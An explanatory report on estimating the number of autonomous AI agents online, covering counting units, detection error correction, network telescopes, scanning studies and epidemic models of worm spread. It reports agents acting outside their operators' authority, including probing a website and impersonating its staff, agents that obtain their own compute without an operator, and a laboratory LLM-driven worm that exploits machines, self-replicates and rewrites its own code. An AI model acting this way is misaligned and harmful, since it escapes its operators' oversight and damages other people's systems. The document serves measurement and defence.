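# Measuring the population of autonomous software agents on the internet

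## What a count of agents would count

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and takes a series of actions online without a person approving each one. Most agents today run on a large language model. The model receives a goal, picks a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result and picks the next step. People use agents to write code, sort customer requests and book restaurants. Attackers use them to break into systems. In 2026, some agents accessed external websites that their developer had not authorised them to touch. Nobody has a census of agents, although their number bears on how much misuse to expect, whether anyone would notice a loss of control, and how much online activity still comes from people.

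A Chinese assessment of computing power put the number of active agents in 2026 at 4.95 million in China and 79.4 million worldwide, according to TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026). The worldwide figure began as a forecast. In July, the market research firm IDC gave 28.6 million active agents for 2025 and expected 79.4 million for 2026, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. The Chinese figure was probably a forecast too, since it came out in September, with three months of the year left. By 4 December, a headline in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, *AIエージェント495万超が稼働中 AIが自ら仕事をこなす時代に* (2026), stated as fact that more than 4.95 million agents were running. Neither TechNode nor TMTPost explains how the figures were calculated.

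Other large numbers are not counts of agents. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports growth of nearly 8,000% in a headline, but that is growth in traffic. The "trillion agents" that an investor predicts in Axios' *The bot population bomb* is a guess based on the size of the human population. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, is more open about its uncertainty. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's hardware could support about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750. That is an estimate of capacity.

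In *The Invisible Economy*, Chopra (2025) called for an "agentic census", arguing that no population data for agents exist, and remarked that the ordinary census works because people have addresses. Agents have no equivalent of an address. They also start, stop and run in parallel copies, so a census-taker would have to decide what to count before working out where to look.

### Choosing the unit

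*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) calls definitions of AI agents "nebulous" and declines to offer another. To be included, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, among other criteria. The index includes 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates. Thirteen are business platforms, and most of these let customers build their own agents, so a single entry may represent one running agent or a million.

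Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, distinguish agents from older automation by whether the software selects its steps while it runs. A scheduled script instead follows steps that its author fixed beforehand, which an observer could mostly list in advance. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on what happens inside the software, so an outsider who sees only three web requests may be unable to apply it.

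Human approval also makes it harder to decide what to count. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user to approve each action by default. Newer users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions switch in more than 40%. If autonomy means acting without step-by-step approval, the same program on the same laptop is an autonomous agent in some sessions and not in others.

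An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent working on one task. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use nearly the same unit, one continuously running session of a model, to forecast how many agents future hardware could support. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the agent. For ordinary customers, the number of instances is close to the number of operators. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of the Claude Code users in its sample run only one or two agents at a time. The two numbers can also be very different, as the OpenAI case below shows.

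Time adds another choice. The *footprint* of a population is all the members that appear over a whole period; the *live population* is the members active at one moment. Both terms come from research on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), where confusion between them has fed long disputes about size. In a steady state a simple relation connects them:

live population = instances started per unit of time × average running time

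A turn in Claude Code, the work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop, has a median length of about 45 seconds. If a million separate instances each ran for 45 seconds, spread evenly over a day, the day's footprint would be a million and the live population at any moment would be about 520. Both figures are correct, and a newspaper could report either as "the number of agents".

### One run, several answers

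OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes the largest single group of agents for which there is a first-hand account. The company reports that its agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that found the proof involved "on the order of 10,000 concurrent agents", and the proof came about 88 hours after the first launch.

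If we assume the group stayed at 10,000 agents, its 88-hour run totals 880,000 agent-hours. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that adds about 100 agents to the average live population of 2026. A count taken on one day of the run would have added 10,000.

Even the yearly average of 100 agents may be too high. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, but OpenAI's own account is less precise. The company moved agents over from other problems only after nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, had answered a related question. If the group reached 10,000 only then, it ran at that size for at most 38 hours, and the yearly average drops to about 43.

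| What one counts | Result for the run |
|---|---|
| Operators | 1 |
| Live instances at the peak | about 10,000 |
| Average live instances over the year | about 100, possibly nearer 43 |
| Messages that the agents sent | 2.7 million |
| Agents visible to outside websites | 0 |

The zero follows from the set-up, in which the agents read a cached copy of the internet. As long as the isolation held, no website or network operator had anything to record. The footprint is less certain. It was at least about 10,000, and larger if instances stopped and others replaced them. OpenAI also moved the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, and whether an agent with a new model counts as the same agent is a matter of convention.

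The industry's favoured unit, "daily active agents", gives no clear count in this case. Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, proposed it as the key measure of success in AI, as Caixin reported in *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026), and IDC built its July report around it. Cheng, in *Baidu wants daily active agents to become AI's next value metric*, explains it as the number of agents that complete useful tasks each day. On a literal reading, the run could count as 10,000 agents or as one on the day of the proof, and perhaps as none on the days before.

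### Three populations

Most agents belong to people and companies with no reason to conceal them from their provider. Billing records, product statistics and surveys can all provide some information about these openly run agents, but websites may still be unable to recognise them. Of the 30 products Staufer and colleagues examined, only seven publish both a stable name for their requests and the address ranges those requests come from. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that websites can verify where they came from.

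Attackers who run agents try to stay hidden. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, a study from Cisco's threat research group Talos, notes that attackers largely use purpose-built infrastructure, which removes some of the traces that agents leave on public services. Evidence of these agents has to come from decoys and from investigating intrusions. Fetterman also points out that a *swarm*, a group of agents that coordinate towards a shared objective, has no fixed size, so a count of swarms cannot be converted into a count of agents.

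*Rogue agents* act outside what their operator intended or authorised, wherever the model is hosted. The operator may be a reputable company that learns of the problem from another organisation's server logs. In a November 2026 incident report, for instance, Epoch AI described agents that probed its website and impersonated its staff during an evaluation by an outside firm. A *self-sustaining agent* obtains its own computing resources and keeps running without an operator. A survey of operators would therefore miss it, and the provider of its computing power might see only a paying customer.

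Rogue agents are hard to separate from authorised ones. A company's records list a rogue agent in its data centre as another authorised instance, and an agent can begin a task as ordinary software and exceed its instructions an hour later. A total for all agents would be almost useless for tracking rogue ones, whose number could grow a hundredfold without noticeably changing the total.

### From the true number to the observed number

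Any observer sees agents from some *vantage point*, a place in the network such as one website, one provider or one block of addresses. What the observer records depends on a short chain:

observed number = true number × chance of entering the observer's view × chance of recognition + false positives

Suppose an observer recognises 500 agents and makes no false identifications. If one agent in ten passes the vantage point and the observer recognises half of those, the true number is 10,000. If only one in ten thousand passes it and the observer still recognises half, the true number is 10 million, and the observer cannot tell from the sightings alone which total is right.

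Each kind of evidence covers only part of the chain. Controlled tests, in which researchers know beforehand which visitors are agents, can be used to estimate the chance of recognition and the rate of false positives, but not the chance that an agent visits. Decoy systems produce few false positives because legitimate users have no reason to visit them, but the chance that an agent visits one is small and usually unknown. A provider can see all of its own customers' agents but no others.

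Even an observer who sees every request may not be able to count the agents making them. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group independent requests from its customers' software into sessions. It therefore analysed individual tool calls, 998,481 of them in one sample, and warns that this overrepresents agents that make long series of calls. Counting agents from records also assumes that each agent leaves exactly one record. That assumption fails if one instance appears as fifty sessions, or if many instances share an address and look like a single visitor. An observer who can't tell when this happens needs another multiplier, the number of agents per record, and generally has no good value for it.

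### When agents are rare

Recognition errors do have a standard correction, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests. The *sensitivity* of a detector is the share of real agents that it flags. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-agents that it flags by mistake, and its *specificity* is 1 minus that rate. *Prevalence* is the share of a stated group, here web sessions, that are agents. The detector's flags come from two places:

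observed share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if no agents were present. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for agents the detector missed. If the detector flags agents and non-agents at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the data can't be used to estimate prevalence.

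If 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are agents, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900 sessions, about 1,000 false alarms. The raw total of roughly 1,090 is eleven times the true number, and only one flag in twelve is correct. The correction works if the error rates are known exactly. The observed share is 0.10899%, and (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0001, or 100 agents.

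If the analyst assumes that specificity is 99.89%, which is too low by 0.01 percentage points, the corrected estimate becomes minus 11 agents. An equal error in the other direction, 99.91%, gives 211. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy that offers an online calculator for this correction, marks results below zero as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. This check would catch the first error but not the second, because 211 is a plausible count.

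Even if the error rates were known exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance from one batch of a million sessions to the next, giving the corrected estimate a 95% range of about 30 to 170.

The same detector works well when agents are common. If 100,000 of the million sessions were agents, the analyst who assumed 99.89% would estimate about 99,900. The estimate is off by roughly 100 agents in both cases, which matters little when counting a large, openly run population but makes the count useless for a handful of rogue agents in the same traffic.

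The obvious remedy is to measure specificity more precisely, but that requires a lot of data. To estimate a rate near 99.9% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 380,000 sessions known to contain no agents. These sessions must also resemble the traffic under study, because a detector that rarely flags office workers as agents may often flag people who use privacy tools or old browsers. If six of 30 leading products pass as ordinary Chrome users, it isn't clear where a researcher could find that many sessions of live web traffic guaranteed to contain no agents.

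## Traffic that reaches unused addresses

A *network telescope* is a block of internet addresses that other networks can reach but no computer uses. The operator records every packet (the small unit in which data crosses the internet) that arrives and sends nothing back. If software picks its targets at random, the operator can calculate from the block's size what share of its probes should land there. For most other vantage points, nobody knows the chance of observing an agent.

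CAIDA, the research centre at the University of California San Diego that runs the largest telescope open to researchers, traces the arriving traffic to several causes. Scanners try address after address to find machines with a particular service or weakness. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next, do the same to find new victims. Other packets are replies from servers under attack. An attacker who floods a server with requests often forges the return addresses at random, so some of the server's answers go to the telescope. Counting every source as an attacker would therefore wrongly include these servers. Mistakes, such as mistyped addresses, add some more traffic.

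### The chance of recording a source

Let p be the fraction of all addresses that the telescope covers, and suppose a source sends r probes a second, each to an address drawn at random from the whole range. A single probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p. In T seconds the source sends rT probes, and if the draws are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^(rT). The chance that the telescope records at least one is therefore

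1 − (1 − p)^(rT)

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) considers a source like Code Red, a 2001 worm, with each infected machine sending about 10 probes a second. The paper calculates that a telescope covering 1/256 of IPv4, the older and still widely used system of about 4.3 billion addresses, has a 99.999% chance of recording such a machine within 4.9 minutes. The machine sends 2,940 probes in that time, and the chance that all of them miss the telescope is (255/256)^2940, or about 0.00001. On average, the first packet arrives after 25.6 seconds. With a telescope of only one address, the average would be more than 13 years.

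A source that sends only 200 probes to random addresses has about a 54% chance of reaching the same telescope at least once. With ten probes, the chance is below 4%.

A telescope would not detect an agent that only opens 200 web pages from search results. In the formula, p is the chance that the source's next target lies inside the telescope, which equals the telescope's share of addresses only if the source chooses targets at random. Moore and colleagues point out that a source that chooses differently makes the telescope behave like one of a different size. For this agent the effective size is zero, because search engines list pages and an address with no server has no pages. The formula therefore gives 1 − (1 − 0)^200 = 0, even for a telescope that covers half of IPv4.

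If a telescope records no packets from an address, that is evidence only about how much random probing the address did. The San Diego telescope now covers 0.254% of IPv4, so if it records nothing from an address all day, one can be 95% confident that the address sent fewer than about 1,200 random probes that day. The machine using the address may still have visited a million websites, because the telescope does not record traffic sent to addresses in use.

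### From packets to machines

An analyst estimates how many probes a source sent by dividing the number of packets the telescope recorded by p, the telescope's share of the addresses. If a telescope with 1/256 of the addresses records 40 packets, the estimate is around 10,000 probes, give or take 3,000.

The number of machines is harder to estimate. Moore and colleagues show that the total number of packets from a population of randomly scanning machines depends only on the number of machines multiplied by their scanning rate. A thousand machines each sending 10 probes a second produce the same total as ten machines each sending 1,000.

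Source addresses help to separate the two cases, but a telescope can miss machines that scan slowly. In one hour, a telescope of 65,536 addresses would record fewer than 43% of the machines infected with Code Red. If every machine scanned at the same known rate, the analyst could estimate the total by dividing the number recorded by the chance of detection. But real rates vary too widely for a single correction to work. Machines infected with Slammer, another worm, averaged about 4,000 probes a second, though some reached 26,000 and those on dial-up modems sent 17.

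Forged source addresses inflate the count. Degen, Kempen and colleagues report in *Through a Smaller Lens* that in April 2025 a burst of packets with forged sources drove the number of apparent sources at the San Diego telescope to 79 times its mean. They removed the burst before counting but warn that forged packets sent more slowly may remain in the data.

### What counts as a scan

Most studies do not count raw sources. They group packets into scans, also called campaigns, and the rules differ.

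In *An Internet-Wide View of Internet-Wide Scanning*, Durumeric, Bailey and Halderman (2014) looked for scans in the traffic reaching 5.5 million unused addresses at Merit Network, a network operator in Michigan. They counted a scan when a source contacted at least 100 of those addresses on the same port (the number that identifies a service on a machine), at an estimated rate of at least 10 probes a second across the whole internet. In January 2014 they found 10.8 million scans from 1.76 million machines, and attributed 4.5 million of the scans to a worm called Conficker. Of the rest, 0.28% covered more than 1% of the IPv4 address space, but these sent 78% of the packets.

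In *Scanning the Scanners*, Richter and Berger (2019) used 89,000 live servers of a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites close to their visitors. The servers' firewalls logged packets sent to ports where no service was running. In November 2018, the researchers found 2.2 million scans, which accounted for 87% of the logged packets.

*Have you SYN me?* (Griffioen, Koursiounis et al., 2024) is the longest of these studies. It uses one or two months of data from each year between 2015 and 2024, collected at about 71,500 unused addresses on average. Scans per month rose from 33,000 in 2015 to 1.3 million in 2024.

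| Study | Addresses watched | Silence that ends a scan | Minimum rate (probes per second) | Random probes needed to reach 100 watched addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durumeric and colleagues | 5.5 million | 8 minutes | 10 | about 67,000 |
| Richter and Berger | 178,000 | 90 minutes | none | about 2.1 million |
| Griffioen and colleagues | about 71,500 | 1 hour | 100 | about 5.2 million |

The last column assumes that the source picks addresses at random from the 3.7 billion open to public traffic. All three studies require 100 contacts, but their telescopes differ in size, so a source would need to send almost 80 times as many probes to meet the threshold in the 2024 study as in the 2014 one. The totals are therefore not comparable. The source that sent 200 random probes would not appear in any of them, even if one of its packets reached the telescope.

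The rules also count each source address as a separate scanner, although one operator can divide a scan among many machines. The problem of telling instances from operators therefore remains even in a field that is decades old. Richter and Berger tested how much this matters by merging similar scans from neighbouring addresses, which raised the share of scan packets that belonged to scans of the full IPv4 range from 27.6% to 37.7%.

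### Researchers in their own data

Much of the traffic comes from organisations that study the internet. Griffioen and colleagues classed sources as institutional if they belonged to organisations that publicly declare their scanning, such as universities and security companies. These made up only 0.16% of source addresses but sent the largest share of packets, 32.63%. Household connections made up most of the source addresses (54.92%) and sent 23.39% of the packets.

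Griffioen and colleagues recommend removing institutional scanners before any analysis, since researchers otherwise end up studying each other's scans. That works for organisations that identify themselves. It is less clear how to handle the rest, because researchers and attackers can use the same tools. *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024) reports that ZMap, a scanner that researchers built for internet surveys, sent 35.4% of the scan packets that reached Merit's telescope in early 2024 over TCP, the main connection protocol. Durumeric and colleagues also observed attackers using ZMap to scan all of IPv4 within 24 hours of the disclosure of new security flaws.

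Even the scanning tool is becoming harder to recognise. By default, ZMap writes the number 54321 into one field of each packet, and other common scanners leave their own marks. In data from Griffioen and colleagues, the share of scanning traffic traceable to four such tools fell from over 95% in 2022 to 39% in 2024. Some operators have removed the marks, and others may have written new tools.

The same telescope received 11 million scanning packets a day in 2015, 283 million in 2020 and 345 million in 2024, although the number of scanning machines has been falling since 2017. Scanning volume is also erratic. In more than half of the large address blocks that scans came from, it typically at least doubled or halved from one week to the next. A rise in scanning would be poor evidence of a rise in agents, because most of the increase had already come by 2020, when language-model agents hardly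 existed.

### Addresses that have names

The servers in Richter and Berger's study offer a natural experiment on how sources find their targets. Each server had two public addresses in the same small block. The domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into addresses, gave visitors one of them. The company used the other only for internal communication. A source that scans at random is equally likely to hit either address, but one that starts from a website's name reaches only the address DNS gives out.

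About 64% of all source addresses sent at least 99% of their packets to the named address, though they contributed only 9.9% of the traffic. Many were not scanners. Some were probably taking part in attacks on particular websites, and others were visiting a site and tried additional ports along the way. Still, the majority of the machines in this record arrived by way of a name, which is also how an agent working from search results would arrive. A telescope has no names to offer. (The study would have missed most web-browsing agents as well, since the firewall did not log packets to the ordinary web ports.)

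Scanners also target some parts of the address range more than others. To find these localised scans, Richter and Berger compared how each scan's packets and the servers were spread over the range. For a random scan the two should match closely, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 in more than 99% of their simulated random scans. About 32% of real scans, accounting for 29% of scan packets, had a correlation below 0.7 and were not aimed at named addresses. These localised scans often targeted home routers. One router port was their second most common target but only the 273rd most common at the San Diego telescope, so anyone relying on the telescope would have badly underestimated that threat.

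More recent data show the same pattern. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) compared 336 silent machines, rented from five cloud providers in April 2025, with the San Diego telescope and a smaller one at SURF, the Dutch research network. It identified 941,000 scanners in total, of which only about 5,600 (0.60%) appeared in all three.

That figure is weak evidence that scanners choose their targets. A source sending 100,000 random probes a second, which is very fast, would land only about seven packets on the cloud machines in 15 minutes, so a slower scanner could easily miss them by chance. The 6,800 scanners that appeared only in the cloud are stronger evidence. The San Diego telescope has about 32,000 times as many addresses, so a random source that reached even two of the cloud machines should have hit the telescope tens of thousands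 of times. These scanners must have selected cloud addresses or skipped the telescope's.

### Shrinking telescopes

IPv4 addresses have become scarce, and telescope operators face pressure to use or sell theirs. Degen and colleagues repeated a 2015 study to see how the loss of address space has affected the method. Since that study, the San Diego telescope has shrunk by 34% and Merit's by 96%. The team added the SURF telescope and analysed a week of traffic from April 2025, using one random hour from each day for the most demanding comparisons.

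The table applies the detection formula to these sizes to show how much detection weakens as telescopes shrink. The first row is the telescope that Moore and colleagues assumed, and the last is the cloud deployment of Kempen and colleagues.

| Telescope | Addresses | Chance of recording 200 random probes | Time to record a source at 10 probes a second, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 of IPv4 | 16.8 million | 54% | 1.3 minutes |
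| San Diego, 2025 | 10.9 million | 40% | 2 minutes |
| Merit, 2025 | 476,000 | 2.2% | 45 minutes |
| SURF, 2025 | 66,300 | 0.3% | 5.4 hours |
| Cloud machines, 2025 | 336 | 0.002% | 44 days |

Degen and colleagues found that the loss matters much less for busy sources. They compared three blocks of 65,536 addresses, one from each telescope, and 37.0% of source addresses appeared in all three within an hour. A scanner that picks targets at random must send at least 74 probes a second to have a 95% chance of appearing in all three in that time. The overlap is higher than the 0.60% in the cloud study partly because the blocks were the same size and partly because a single packet was enough to count a source.

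Monitoring more addresses also brings diminishing returns. At Merit, a block of 256 addresses received packets from a median of 28.5 sources per address each hour, compared with 1.2 per address in a block 256 times larger. The larger block therefore recorded only about eleven times as many sources in total. That ratio would be close to 256 if every source were a slow random scanner, and close to 1 if every source were very fast. Actual sources vary in speed, and a small telescope mainly misses the slow ones.

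Smaller telescopes also miss many attack victims, which they detect through the victims' replies to forged traffic. Merit's largest block recorded only 13.2% of the victims that San Diego's recorded, while San Diego's recorded 95.4% of those at Merit. Observing for longer makes up for some of the difference. San Diego needed 5 minutes to receive traffic from a tenth of the networks on the internet, Merit needed 2 hours and SURF needed 12 hours. Degen and colleagues conclude that scattered small telescopes can be a cheap substitute for many purposes, but that faint events still require large ones. They also found that San Diego's blocks received traffic from at least 19.9% fewer sources per address than blocks of equal size elsewhere, perhaps because some scanners are set to skip the telescope.

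Missing data also complicates long-run comparisons. In *Merit Network Telescope*, Ismail, Hammad and colleagues (2025) examined Merit's archive from October 2005 to June 2025, which should contain one file for every hour. They found that 28,549 files were missing, about one in six, and that more than half of the gaps fall between 2011 and 2014.

### Why IPv6 defeats random sampling

IPv6, the newer addressing system, has 2^128 addresses. A scanner sending a million probes a second can cover all of IPv4 in about 72 minutes. At the same speed, it would need about 585,000 years to cover the 2^64 addresses of one ordinary IPv6 subnet, the part of a network that might serve a single office.

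The same arithmetic applies to the telescope operator. A block of 2^96 IPv6 addresses is vastly larger than the whole IPv4 internet, but a random IPv6 probe would land in it only once in 4.3 billion tries, the same odds as hitting a single address in IPv4. In practice there are almost no random probes to sample. Guessing is too slow a way to find live machines, so scanners look for hints about which addresses are in use.

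Experiments confirm that these hints strongly affect traffic. *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners and Their Adaption to BGP* (2025) compares four telescopes. Networks use a system called BGP to announce which addresses they carry. The two telescopes whose blocks were announced separately received 10,000 to 1,000,000 times as much traffic as the two whose blocks were part of a larger announcement. At one telescope, some scanners specifically targeted the only address with a DNS entry.

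*Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics* (2025) describes a network telescope set up to attract traffic. The telescope received almost 70% of the unsolicited traffic across three telescopes, and 98.4% of the traffic it received went to "honeyprefixes", address blocks that served as bait.

An IPv6 telescope can reveal a good deal about how scanners search. But the amount of traffic it receives depends on how conspicuous the operator has made the block, so it works more like a decoy than a random sample, and dividing by p no longer gives a meaningful estimate.

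### Language-model agents in telescope data

As of early December 2026, no known study looks for language-model agents in telescope data. The most closely related work instead observes agents near the machines they run on. *ANT* (2026) presents a dataset of network traffic recorded on the user's side while agents carried out tasks. It shows that bursts of traffic accompany the steps of a task, even though encryption hides the content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which covers finding unapproved agents on company computers, cites AgentPrint, a system that identifies which agent produced a stretch of traffic. AgentPrint reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

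These methods rely on the back-and-forth between an agent, its model and its tools. A telescope receives none of that traffic, because it gets at most a request to open a connection and doesn't answer it. Some actions don't send any packets from the user's machine to the outside website. For example, *ANT* notes that Claude Code hands web searches to the model provider's servers, and that the local traffic goes mainly there.

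An agent with access to a command line can run a scanner. If it runs ZMap with the usual settings, its packets carry the same mark as those from a student's survey or an attacker's script, and the telescope operator has no way to tell which scans a language model started. Some of the scans in recent telescope records may well come from agents, but nobody can currently say how many.

Telescopes could still give early warning of a rogue agent that spread from machine to machine by probing random addresses, as the old worms did. At 10 probes a second, a single infected machine would probably show up at the San Diego telescope within two minutes. But Kempen and colleagues found hundreds of thousands of scanners there in less than three weeks, so one new machine would hardly stand out until more machines were infected.

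Better attribution would require information from outside the telescope. A cloud provider that knew which of its addresses had run agents, and when, could look for those addresses in a telescope's archive. That would at least show how often known agents scan at random, and how much of the agent population telescopes can never detect.

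## Epidemic models and the growth of replicating software

A series of telescope counts can show how fast copies of a program multiply, even though a single count gives little idea of how many exist. Researchers who studied computer worms borrowed a model from epidemiology for this purpose. The model fitted the early growth of the large outbreaks of 2001 and 2003 well, but several of its assumptions fail for AI agents.

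### The basic model

The simplest version describes an outbreak with one equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

I is the number of machines running a copy at time t, and dI/dt is its growth rate. N is the number of machines that could run a copy, including those that already do. The contact rate β is the number of machines that one copy infects per unit of time while almost all of the N machines are still uninfected. The bracket is the share of the N machines that are still uninfected. As it shrinks, copies more often reach machines that already have the worm.

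Early in an outbreak I is tiny compared with N, so the bracket is close to 1 and dI/dt ≈ βI. The solution is I(t) = I₀e^(βt), where I₀ is the number of copies at the start. The population has doubled when e^(βt) = 2, which gives

early doubling time = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.69 / β

If each copy infects 0.1 machines a day, the population doubles about every seven days. New infections peak at βN/4 per unit of time, when half the targets are infected, and then decline.

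For a worm that probes random IPv4 addresses, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) gives β = rN/2^32, where r is the number of probes per unit of time and N/2^32 is the chance that a probe reaches a vulnerable machine. Patching half the vulnerable machines therefore halves both N and β.

### Removal and the threshold

Owners reboot, patch and disconnect infected machines. If they remove a fraction γ of the infected machines per unit of time, the equation becomes

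dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − γI

The early growth rate is now β − γ, so the population grows only if β/γ is above 1. A copy survives for 1/γ on average and produces β/γ new copies in that time. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 per day, the population doubles about every seven days. If defenders raise γ to 0.5, it stops growing.

This equation assumes that a cleaned machine can be reinfected. This was true of Code Red, because rebooting removed the worm but left the machine vulnerable. Under this assumption, the population levels off at N(1 − γ/β), or 20% of the targets in the example. Patching, however, permanently removes a machine from the vulnerable pool. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié analyse a model with this kind of permanent removal, in which growth ends once too few vulnerable machines remain.

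The threshold gave little protection against the fast worms. Moore and colleagues point out that worms spread orders of magnitude faster than older viruses, which needed human help, but repairs were no faster. Fixing the underlying flaw on most of the machines hit by Code Red took 16 days. At the worm's early rate, one copy could have infected more than 600 machines in that time if targets had not run out.

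Chance matters a great deal when there are few copies. If copies independently reproduce at a constant rate β and disappear at a constant rate γ, a single copy and all its descendants die out with probability γ/β. In the example that is 80%, even though the population grows on average. Several agents could therefore escape and vanish before one established itself. Outbreaks that take hold also vary in speed. In 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red by Moore and colleagues, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but about 80% in the fastest runs.

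### Code Red and Slammer

The Code Red worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown recorded more than 359,000 infected addresses in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. They counted an address only if it had sent at least two connection requests to nonexistent machines. The worm's early growth fitted the model with β = 1.6 per hour.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, obtained a rate of 1.8 per hour from the probes arriving at a single site. They explained the curve by how many machines are already searching and how many targets each can still find, which together determine the number of new infections. Their equation assumes that every infected machine searches at the same rate, picks targets at random and stays infected, and it ignores patching during the outbreak.

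They fitted the model to the hourly number of probes, which rises in step with the number of copies. The number of distinct addresses lags because a small site can take hours to record a new copy.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread far faster, infecting more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses recorded in half an hour. This is a lower bound, because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from ever probing the monitored addresses.

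| | Code Red, July 2001 | Slammer, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Infected addresses recorded | more than 359,000 | 74,856 |
| Fitted β | 1.6 to 1.8 per hour | 7 per minute (±1) |
| Published doubling time | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from ln 2 / β | 23 to 26 minutes | 6 seconds |

Both published doubling times are longer than the formula gives and instead match 1/β, the time one copy needs to infect one more machine. New copies also start searching for machines to infect, so the population grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in that time. The doubling times that people still quote for these worms are therefore probably about 44% too long.

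Code Red stopped spreading at midnight and started again on 1 August, when β was only 0.7 per hour. Since β is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, Staniford and colleagues inferred that slightly less than 40% of them remained. Yet Moore and colleagues recorded about 275,000 infected addresses that day, 77% of the July total. The two estimates differ by about a factor of two, even though both methods are reasonable and the worm was simple. Machines that changed address may have inflated the August count, or the remaining machines may have scanned more slowly, which would lower β without any patching.

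### Early warning from partial counts

Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, tried to estimate β while an outbreak was still small. In their design, monitors count the probes that reach unused addresses each minute. When the count exceeds twice its normal level for three consecutive minutes, the system starts a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate of the growth rate with each new observation. If the estimate settles around a positive constant, the system reports a worm. If it stays near zero or keeps fluctuating, the system treats the surge as noise.

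The filter does not require the fraction of probes observed as an input, because a constant fraction has no effect on the growth rate. If monitors near infected machines also measure the probe rate r, the size of the vulnerable population follows from N = 2^32 β/r.

In a simulated Code Red outbreak with about a million monitored addresses, the filter started after 128 minutes. Its estimate, which serves as the early warning, had stabilised by 199 to 223 minutes, when the worm had infected 1% to 2% of vulnerable machines (3,600 to 7,200).

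Rohloff and Basar are more pessimistic, arguing mathematically that passive monitoring of local addresses cannot detect a randomly scanning worm both quickly and with few false alarms, even under ideal conditions. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as quick detection.

The simulated noise was also low by today's standards. It was based on a network of 65,536 addresses that received about 110 stray web probes an hour. In 2024, the slightly larger telescope in the study by Griffioen and colleagues received about 14 million scanning packets an hour. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one covers all ports, but a threshold of twice the normal level would probably trigger many false starts now.

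The filter is also less able to identify replication among agents. In 2003, steady exponential growth over a few hours was good evidence of a worm because little else grew that way, but over months, ordinary adoption can produce the same curve. If customers launched twice as many agents every quarter, the filter would estimate a stable positive β even if no agent had copied itself.

### A worm driven by a language model

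In June 2026, a team led from the University of Toronto's CleverHans Lab reported the first experiment in which a worm used a language model to work out its own attacks (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The team released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, for seven days each time. The network included Linux and Windows machines and simulated smart devices, each with at least one planted weakness.

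The worm used an unmodified open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) that fits on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). Each copy scanned the network, chose a machine, looked for a weakness, tried to gain administrator rights and then installed another copy. The copies worked as a swarm, reserving targets so that no two attacked the same machine and sharing the passwords they found.

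On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The paper reports a successful exploitation rate of 73.8%, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified. The longest chains of copies ran to seven generations. Of the attempts to exploit a machine, 44% succeeded. The rest failed mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code, but other copies tried the difficult machines again.

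The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so the researchers did not trust its logs. They counted a machine as infected only if separate probes confirmed it, a check that nobody has for every machine outside a laboratory.

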